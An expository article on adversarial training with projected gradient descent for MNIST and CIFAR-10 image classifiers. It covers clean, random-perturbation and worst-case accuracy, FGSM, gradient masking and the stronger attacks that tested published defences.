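# Adversarial training with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10: its effect on average-case and worst-case accuracy

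## How a classifier is scored on clean, randomly perturbed and adversarial images

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs altered to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture a label such as "7" or "frog". A classifier that labels ordinary pictures well can still fail on altered copies that a person could hardly tell from the originals. These copies are called adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common way to find them, changes a picture in several small steps, each meant to raise the classifier's error, and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original. In PGD training, the network learns from pictures that PGD has just altered, whereas standard training uses the original pictures.

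*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applied adversarial training with PGD to two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a lot of later work has kept to the same two. A network has separate accuracies on unchanged test images, on images with random changes, and on images with the most damaging changes allowed. Adversarial training can raise one of these and lower another, so its measured effect depends on which accuracy is used.

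### The datasets, the loss and the input gradient

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, give its size as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no writer in common between the two sets. Each image is a 28×28 grid of grey values, so a network receives 784 numbers. The source images were pure black and white, and grey appeared only when the makers resized the digits and smoothed their edges. (This turns out to matter a good deal for the size of perturbation that MNIST can bear.)

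CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. One percentage point of test accuracy is therefore 100 images on either dataset. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values per image. The files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1.

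For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong answers can dominate the average loss while barely changing the accuracy, which counts each image only as right or wrong.

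Standard training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. As MIT's *lecture 11* explains, an attacker instead holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible. The attacker guides this search with the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Computing it takes the same backward pass through the network that training uses.

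### The perturbation ball and its radius

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 5, so researchers fix a set of allowed changes in advance. The most common choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε (epsilon) around an image, which contains all images whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. If δ (delta) is the list of changes, the condition is |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. The limit applies separately to red, green and blue in colour images, and all altered values must stay between 0 and 1. The ball is a cube in 784 dimensions for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. It is called a ball because it contains every point within distance ε of the image, where the ℓ∞ norm measures distance by the largest change to any single value.

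Accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without the attack's radius. Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. These became the usual values, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) keeps 0.3 for MNIST and halves the CIFAR-10 radius to 4/255.

The MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius, mainly because most MNIST pixels are black or white. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of at most 0.3 cannot move a pixel from below 0.2 or above 0.8 across 0.5, so rounding every pixel to black or white at that threshold gives the same result as before the change for at least 94% of the pixels. Rounding therefore recovers most of the digit's shape, even though a perturbation of 0.3 looks large. In photographs,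 intermediate shades carry much of the content, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* offers no comparable rule for them.

The distance between classes also limits how large ε can be. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that the closest pair of training images with different labels is 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. If 2ε reaches the distance between two such images, the balls of radius ε around them overlap, and no classifier can be right throughout both because an image in the overlap would need two labels. At ε = 0.3, the balls around differently labelled MNIST images stay apart, since 0.6 is less than 0.737, but some of those on CIFAR-10 would overlap.

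This limit explains only part of the difference. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) compares half the smallest distance with the usual radius, giving 0.369 against 0.3 for MNIST and 0.106 against 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST radius is thus about four fifths of the limit and the CIFAR-10 radius less than a third. (*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports larger values for the smallest distance, 0.88 and 0.27, but from subsets of 10,000 images, and a smaller sample has fewer close pairs.) The rest of the difference is a judgement about how much alteration still counts as small. In any case, the radius has a hard ceiling of 0.5, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than that can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

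Scoring inside the ball assumes that every image in it still deserves the original label, which is sometimes false on MNIST. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change what people see while staying within the radius. For a given digit, their program looked for an image of another class that small shifts and rotations bring close to it, and used that image as a target. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. At radius 0.3, 21% of the automated attempts and 26% of the manual ones succeeded, and at 0.4, 37% and 88% did. A network that keeps the original label on such an image is scored as correct, even though most of the judges disagree with it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows the same flaw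 in the rounding rule, using pairs of images that people label differently but that become identical after rounding. So even a perfect score at radius 0.3 on MNIST would only roughly measure how well a network recognizes digits.

### Three losses and the matching accuracies

L(x, y) is the loss on image x with correct label y, and E is an average over images. The three objectives differ only in what happens to the image before it enters the network.

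| What the network reads | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | Clean loss: E[ L(x, y) ] | Clean accuracy: share of test images labelled correctly |
| The image plus a random δ from the ball | Average loss in the ball: E[ average over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] | Random-perturbation accuracy: share of correct answers over images and random draws |
| The image plus the most damaging δ in the ball | Worst-case loss: E[ maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] | Worst-case accuracy: share of test images that no δ in the ball can make the network misclassify |

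Standard training minimises the first loss over the training images. Noise training, which uses randomly perturbed images, aims to minimise the second. PGD training aims to minimise the third, using PGD to approximate the exact maximum. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) gives the random and worst-case objectives, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives all three. Replacing L with an error that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one turns each formula in the middle column into one minus the accuracy beside it. For the worst case, as Robey and colleagues explain, the error is 1 if any perturbation in the ball causes a misclassification. Worst-case accuracy is also called robust accuracy and, in Yang and colleagues' paper, astuteness.

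For any network, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the ball contains the unperturbed image. It cannot exceed the exact random-perturbation accuracy either, because an image classified correctly under every perturbation in the ball is also classified correctly under the random ones. Worst-case loss is at least as high as the other two losses for the same reasons. Clean accuracy can be higher or lower than random-perturbation accuracy, since noise may turn a wrong classification into a correct one.

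The three accuracies also differ in how well they can be measured. Clean accuracy needs one evaluation per test image. For random-perturbation accuracy, Robey and colleagues draw 100 perturbations per image uniformly from the ball and average the results; more draws reduce the sampling error. No such procedure exists for worst-case accuracy. Finding the maximum loss means searching a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which the loss has many separate peaks, so an attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that works. If an attack leaves 6,000 of 10,000 test images correctly labelled, worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack could lower this bound but not raise it. The denominator is the whole test set, including images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation.

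### Right on 99.9% of the ball and still a failure

A calculation with invented numbers shows how far the scores can part on a single image. Suppose a simplified network has to tell a 7 from a 1, and the picture shows a 7. The network computes one score s. It answers "7" when s is above zero, and its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). On the clean image s is 3, for a loss of 0.05. Let all 784 pixels have the same slight influence, so that under a perturbation

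s = 3 + 0.2 × (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₇₈₄),

with each δ between −0.3 and 0.3. (The example ignores the rule that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.)

A random perturbation raises some pixels and lowers others, so the effects on s largely cancel. The change in s averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √784 × 0.3/√3, or about 0.97. The network makes an error only when s drops by more than 3.09 standard deviations, which takes it below zero, so it is right on about 99.9% of the ball. Its average loss there is about 0.07, only slightly higher than on the clean image.

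An attacker can choose the perturbation instead of drawing it at random. The input gradient has the same sign at every pixel, so the attacker lowers all the pixels together. Lowering each pixel by 0.02, one fifteenth of the allowance, is enough to take s to −0.14 and change the predicted class. The full shift of 0.3 takes s to −44 and the loss to 44. This image adds 1 to the count for clean accuracy, 0.999 for random-perturbation accuracy and 0 for worst-case accuracy.

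The gap between random and worst-case perturbations comes from the number of pixels. If one pixel had all the influence, so that s = 3 + 156.8 × δ, the worst case would be the same, but a random perturbation would cause a failure 47% of the time. With the influence spread over 784 pixels, a tester who tried 100 random perturbations of the image would see no failures about nine times in ten.

Whether such an image should count as a failure is disputed. Rice and colleagues object that worst-case scoring can overstate the risk from regions of practically no volume. They also grant that random draws can overlook small but non-negligible regions with high loss. The objection is weak when there is a deliberate attacker, because following the gradient leads to the bad region however small it is. For disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise, the risk depends on the region's volume,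 so a score of zero for this image would be badly misleading.

### Two meanings of "average case"

In this literature, "average case" can mean an average over unmodified test images, which gives clean accuracy, or an average over both test images and random perturbations of each image, which gives random-perturbation accuracy. Rice and colleagues use the second sense. Robey and colleagues use both in one paper. They call standard training the average-case approach in their introduction, but in their experiments they use the phrase for the objective with random perturbations.

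Accuracy on clean images and accuracy on perturbed images can move in opposite directions. Three hypothetical networks, each tested on the same 100 images, illustrate this. Network A labels every clean image correctly but misclassifies 20% of the ball around each one. Network B misclassifies 10 of the clean images and every point in the balls around them, but labels the other 90 correctly throughout their balls. Network C labels every clean image correctly but misclassifies 10% of each ball.

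| Network | Clean accuracy | Random-perturbation accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 0% |

B's average-case accuracy is ten points lower than A's in the first sense and ten points higher in the second. B and C have the same random-perturbation accuracy, but B's errors all fall on a few images, while C is wrong on a small part of every image's ball. Robey and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes the two, which they call "quantile accuracy" (tail accuracy from here on). It counts an image as correct if the network is right on at least a set fraction of the image's ball. With the fraction set at 99%, B scores 90% and C scores zero.

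## 2014 to 2017: from one-step attacks to training against PGD

The simplified network that told a 7 from a 1 failed because an attacker could make hundreds of tiny pixel changes that all pushed its output the wrong way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that real networks fail for much the same reason. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the most damaging change inside the ball moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so at a fixed radius the shift grows with the number of pixels. Earlier explanations had instead blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

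### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss is not a weighted sum of pixel values, but near a given image a linear function may come close to it: L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ·g, where g is the input gradient. To make the right-hand side as large as possible inside the ball, an attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image, while the earlier attack ran a slow optimization for each one. On MNIST at radius 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) to 89.4%. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached 87.15% error at radius 0.1, but this radius is not comparable with 8/255 because Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values. For logistic regression, which computes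 a single weighted sum, FGSM finds the true worst case. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under FGSM at radius 0.25.

FGSM needed so little computation that it was practical to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss equally between clean images and FGSM images computed against the current network. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs for a maxout network with 1,600 units per layer. At this stage, adversarial training seemed to improve clean accuracy by reducing overfitting.

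Training with random noise did not give this protection. Error on FGSM images was 90.4% after training with uniform random noise of the same radius, and 86.2% after training with a random shift of exactly ±0.25 at each pixel. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they rarely produce a hard training example.

### Why training on one-step examples fails

The drop to 17.9% measures resistance only to FGSM. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) also tried attacks that take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result to the ball. They trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At radius 16 on the 0–255 scale, this raised accuracy under the same attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to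 the clean accuracy of 77.6%. Under the multi-step version of that attack, the adversarially trained network got 1.5% of the images right and a standard network 0.7%. Under a multi-step version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the standard one, with 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

A network trained on FGSM images labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of FGSM images at radius 8. Kurakin and colleagues named this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient and then applies a simple, predictable change, so the perturbation contains information about the label that the network can learn to use. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the correct label. They also re-examined the MNIST network of 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, too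 few to outweigh the errors that FGSM caused.

The effect may not depend on the correct label, though. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with an attack that did not use the label. Its explanation is that, after one-step training, the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image can point in slightly opposed directions, so a full step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss.

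*Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives a more general explanation. A network can reach a low loss on FGSM images either by becoming accurate throughout the ball or by developing a loss so sharply curved near each training image that the gradient there no longer points toward high losses. In the second case, FGSM produces weak perturbations, so the training loss is low even though strong perturbations still exist.

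Several measurements on MNIST at radius 0.3 fit the second case. Before FGSM training, the loss one network suffered under FGSM was 17% of its loss under a strong multi-step attack. After training, this figure rounded to 0%. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised another FGSM-trained network's error from 4.3% to 40.6%. A third had an error of 3.7% on FGSM perturbations computed from its own gradient, but 29.3% on those computed from a different, undefended network. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not, so this reversal is good evidence that the gradient has become uninformative. Randomly deleting input pixels during training mostly prevented the problem, probably because it made the training perturbations more varied.

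How badly one-step training fails depends on the radius. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is often nearly linear in a small ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same point as a longer search. This no longer holds at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their larger FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% on FGSM images, above its clean accuracy of 90.3%, but 0.0% under a seven-step attack. It still scored 95.0% when a random step was added before FGSM, so that test, which revealed the failure of the MNIST networks, would have missed it here.

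The failure can also begin partway through training. In a CIFAR-10 table from Cevher's lecture slides for *Mathematics of Data* (2023), an FGSM-trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 42.6% at its best point to 1.5% at the end of training. The table doesn't give the radius. Researchers later found ways to stop this collapse, but in 2017 the obvious remedy was to use more attack steps.

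### The min-max objective and the PGD loop

Kurakin and colleagues had already tried multi-step attacks in training on ImageNet. They gained no resistance and suggested that much larger networks might be needed. Mądry and colleagues took up the idea on the two smaller datasets, starting from the guarantee they wanted. They looked for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

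The inner problem is to find the perturbation that maximises a fixed network's loss, and the outer problem is to choose weights that minimise this worst-case loss. If this loss were close to zero, no perturbation in the ball could do much harm, however an attacker found it. FGSM is a crude one-step attempt at the inner problem, and PGD is a more thorough one. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimization, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

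The full training loop on a batch of images is as follows.

1. For each image x, draw a starting perturbation δ uniformly at random from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ, using the current weights.
3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Project the result back into the ball by clipping each entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and keep the pixel values in their valid range.
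5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels, and update the weights once to reduce it.

The perturbed images replace the clean ones, whereas the 2014 recipe mixed the two. Because the weights keep changing, the loop attacks an image again each time it comes up, from a new random start. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in several restarts within one batch. The name "projected gradient descent" is a little misleading, since the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss, and Cevher calls the usual name incorrect.

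Suppose steps 1 to 5 are applied to one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, with ε = 8 and a step size of 2, both on the 0–255 scale, and the random start shifts the pixel by +3. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, the first step takes the shift to 5 and the second to 7. The third would take it to 9, which is outside the ball, so the projection cuts it back to 8. The shift stays at 8 while the gradient remains positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the gradient negative, the next step takes the shift down to 6. FGSM would have set the shift to +8 or −8 in a single step, with no later steps to correct it. Each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size, which makes the step size easier to choose.

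For training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at radius 0.3 on MNIST, and seven steps of 2 at radius 8 on CIFAR-10. Each weight update therefore takes 41 gradient computations per image on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10, compared with one in standard training. These attacks are still too short to cross the whole ball. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 change a pixel by at most 14, so a perturbation that starts at −8 can reach +6 but not +8. On MNIST, 40 steps change a pixel by at most 0.4, so a perturbation that starts at −0.3 can only reach +0.1. A longer attack at test time can therefore reach corners of the ball that some of the training attacks could not.

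### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though it came from an attack on the current weights and would change with them. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted the same issue with FGSM, where gradient descent cannot anticipate how the attacker will react because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere.

Danskin's theorem, an optimization result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which training can ignore the reaction. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that the set of allowed perturbations is compact (the ball is, being closed and bounded), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, which equals

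φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*).

If there is only one maximiser δ*, the gradient of φ is simply ∇θ g(θ, δ*), the gradient that step 6 uses.

For g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −1 and 1, the maximum over δ at θ = 0.6 is 0.18, reached at δ = 0.6. With δ held at 0.6, the slope of g in θ is 0.6. For θ between −1 and 1, the maximum is φ(θ) = θ²/2, whose slope at 0.6 is also 0.6. The attacker's best δ changes with θ, but g is flat in δ at its peak, so a tiny change in δ there does not affect the slope.

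Neural networks only partly meet the theorem's conditions. Their usual units, ReLUs, leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues disregarded this because the kinks have measure zero, so training should almost never land on one.

A more serious gap is that the theorem requires a global maximum, while PGD finds local ones. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller region of the ball. For that region, the theorem implies that the update reduces the loss for the perturbation PGD found, though not necessarily for others elsewhere in the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies instead on good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*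 (2023) notes that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the weight update misleading. FGSM training at a large radius is a severe example of this.

The third problem is an error that went uncorrected for years. Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem, stating that for any maximiser, a small step against the gradient there lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Slides by Cevher, a co-author of that paper, contain a very simple one. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient in θ is 1, so a step of any size against it moves θ below zero and increases |θ|. In their proof of the corollary, Mądry and colleagues showed that the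 worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. This inference holds when there is one maximiser, but with several the loss can rise in both directions.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that takes several maximisers into account. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalization (a common rescaling of the signals between layers), and they write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher also says that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter. The justification for step 6 is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on PGD-perturbed training images fell steadily during training on both datasets.

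### How well PGD solves the inner problem

PGD follows the gradient, so it might easily stop at a local maximum of the loss that is lower than the global maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, starting from 100,000 random points for each image and continuing until the loss levelled off. On both standard and PGD-trained networks, the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

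The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point in the ball. So the damaging perturbations extend beyond a few isolated peaks, but a random draw still tends to miss them, much as in the 7-or-1 example.

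From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power. They also ran PGD on an objective from Carlini and Wagner instead of the cross-entropy loss. This attack was slightly weaker on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it left 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps on the cross-entropy loss.

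The restarts are good evidence that the starting point has little effect on the loss PGD reaches, but weaker evidence that the true maximum is no higher. All 100,000 runs use the same rule to increase the same loss, so if that rule tends to miss some part of the ball, every run can miss it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated peaks with much higher loss may exist, and argue only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

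A high loss also doesn't guarantee a misclassification, which is what a test of worst-case accuracy needs to find. Cevher illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51, a misclassification with a cross-entropy loss of only 0.71. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other three classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Its loss is 1.35, but the prediction is still "dog". An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second perturbation and cause no error. Solving the inner problem well can therefore miss misclassifications, and later attacks exploited this gap.

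### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. Standard training gave it a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but FGSM at radius 0.3 cut its accuracy to 6.4%. After PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under the same attack.

Accuracy fell gradually as the attacks got stronger. With one start, Mądry and colleagues report 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and 91.8% with 100 steps. With the best of 20 starts, they report 90.4% with 40 steps and 89.3% with 100. Accuracy was still falling at the strongest attack they tried, so there was reason to suspect that the true worst-case accuracy was lower.

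For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained two residual networks (deep networks with shortcuts between layers), one narrow and one with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on all 10,000 test images, with attacks at radius 8/255.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
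| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, far higher than FGSM training achieved. Mądry and colleagues still called the result far from satisfactory. Clean accuracy also fell much more than on MNIST. Errors on 10,000 clean images rose from 480 to 1,270 on CIFAR-10, compared with a rise from 80 to 120 on MNIST.

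PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of these networks did less damage than those computed on the network itself, the opposite of the pattern that revealed the problem with FGSM-trained networks. The copy's perturbations lowered accuracy to 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10 at worst. If PGD training had only made the gradients useless, these perturbations could well have been the more harmful ones. Perturbations computed on a standard CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%.

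PGD-trained models were at least as accurate at any smaller radius as at the training radius, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had found that one-step training at a single radius protected only at that radius. PGD training gave less protection above the training radius, and on MNIST accuracy fell sharply soon after 0.3.

It is debatable how much of the MNIST result is due to PGD training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* tests the rounding rule on a network with standard training. At radius 0.3, a multi-step attack caused at most 11.4% error, about the same as for the PGD-trained network. Accuracy fell to 65% for both networks when the attacker went slightly beyond the permitted changes, rotating each digit by 20 degrees before applying the usual perturbation. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Because rounding does not offer the same protection for photographs, the CIFAR-10 result is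 a better guide to what PGD training contributes by itself.

### Larger networks, and small ones that collapse to one class

Network size strongly affected all these results. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one. Among PGD-trained networks, the tenfold increase in width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but raised accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1 points.

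Mądry and colleagues explain geometrically why PGD training needs more capacity. A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but if each point is replaced with a cube, the boundary may have to bend around the corners. On MNIST, they started with a tiny network, with convolutional layers of two and four filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Larger networks reached a lower loss on the PGD-perturbed images. After PGD training, the smallest networks gave every image the same class, even though standard training on clean images made them accurate classifiers.

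Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved that for linear models, once the radius is large enough, a constant classifier minimises the worst-case loss. Such a classifier is inaccurate, but no perturbation can change its answer. They illustrate the result with a model that has one weight θ and one input x = 1. Its loss is ln(1 + exp(θx)), so on clean data a strongly negative θ is best. At radius 0.6 the attacker can move x anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6, where it stays positive, so a negative θ still works. At radius 1.2 the range is −0.2 to 2.2. The attacker now picks −0.2 if θ is negative and 2.2 if θ is positive, and the loss exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) in both cases. Setting θ to zero gives a loss of ln 2 for every x, so the model with the lowest worst-case loss at this radius is one that ignores its input.

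The theorem does not cover deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in them. During the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10, gradients were smaller at larger radii, and the weights took longer to leave the poor region where they began. PGD training also favours dead ReLU units, which output zero whatever the input, because a perturbation cannot affect them. If every unit in one layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image, so the network gives every image the same output. The layers before it receive no gradient and stop learning, and further training cannot revive the dead layer. This happens mostly in narrow networks at large radii, where a few dead units are enough to block a whole layer.

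## 2018 to 2020: stronger attacks test the worst-case accuracy

The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues first published, 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that theirs missed. They therefore invited other researchers to attack two PGD-trained networks, in *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). At first they released only the training code and architecture, and some months later they published the weights too. They ranked attacks by how accurate the networks remained on the 10,000 test images.

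### Gradients that mislead the attacker

PGD can fail on an image because no damaging perturbation exists, or because the gradient gives no useful direction. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. FGSM training produced it by accident, and some defences cause it by design. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of ten grey levels before the network reads the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its level the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. A slightly larger change does alter the level, and the network may be as easy to fool as it was without the rounding.

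In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers from one machine-learning conference. Most of the papers proposed defences, and all claimed to withstand attackers who know the weights. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

The attacks work around three causes of bad gradients. The first is a step in the defence with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network unchanged but computes the gradient as if a similar smooth function replaced that step. If the step barely changes the image, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient computation. The second cause is a defence that changes the image or the network at random. The gradient from one run reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws. The third is a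 long optimization loop that the defence runs on the image, which can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables whose gradients don't vanish or explode.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. The original results already contained a warning sign known from FGSM-trained networks, since perturbations computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, more than the direct attack did.

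Two other CIFAR-10 defences fell further at the same radius. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off units at random, dropped to 0% accuracy; its inventors had tested it only with one-step attacks. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up each image before classification, dropped from 46% to 9%. The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN on MNIST, kept 55%. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reduced two more defences to 0%. Ordinary PGD was enough to break one of them once the attackers ran it through the whole system, including the component that removed noise.

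Athalye and colleagues' attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PGD training to 47%, but they could not refute any of its inventors' claims. The only other method to withstand their attacks was cascade adversarial training, which is related to PGD training. Its claimed accuracy was much lower, about 15% at radius 0.015, where PGD training kept over 70%.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking. Masking is likely if one-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones, if attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than those with it, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An attack's success rate should also rise with the perturbation radius and reach 100% when the radius is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had run all these checks. Passing them is reassuring, but the list may not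 cover every case of gradient masking.

### What ordinary PGD misses

Even when gradients are informative, PGD can stop at a perturbation that isn't the worst case. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a linear classifier. In a version with invented numbers, the image is a single number, which the attacker may shift by δ between −1 and 1. The correct class always scores 0, and the two wrong classes score 0.9δ − 1 and −1.1δ − 1.

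An attacker who raises the score of whichever wrong class is currently higher will increase δ from any positive starting point. The run ends at δ = 1, where the first wrong class scores −0.1 and the classification is still correct. From a negative starting point, the run ends at δ = −1, where the other wrong class scores 0.1 and the attack succeeds. One random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two starts have a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. An attacker who targets each wrong class separately always succeeds in two runs.

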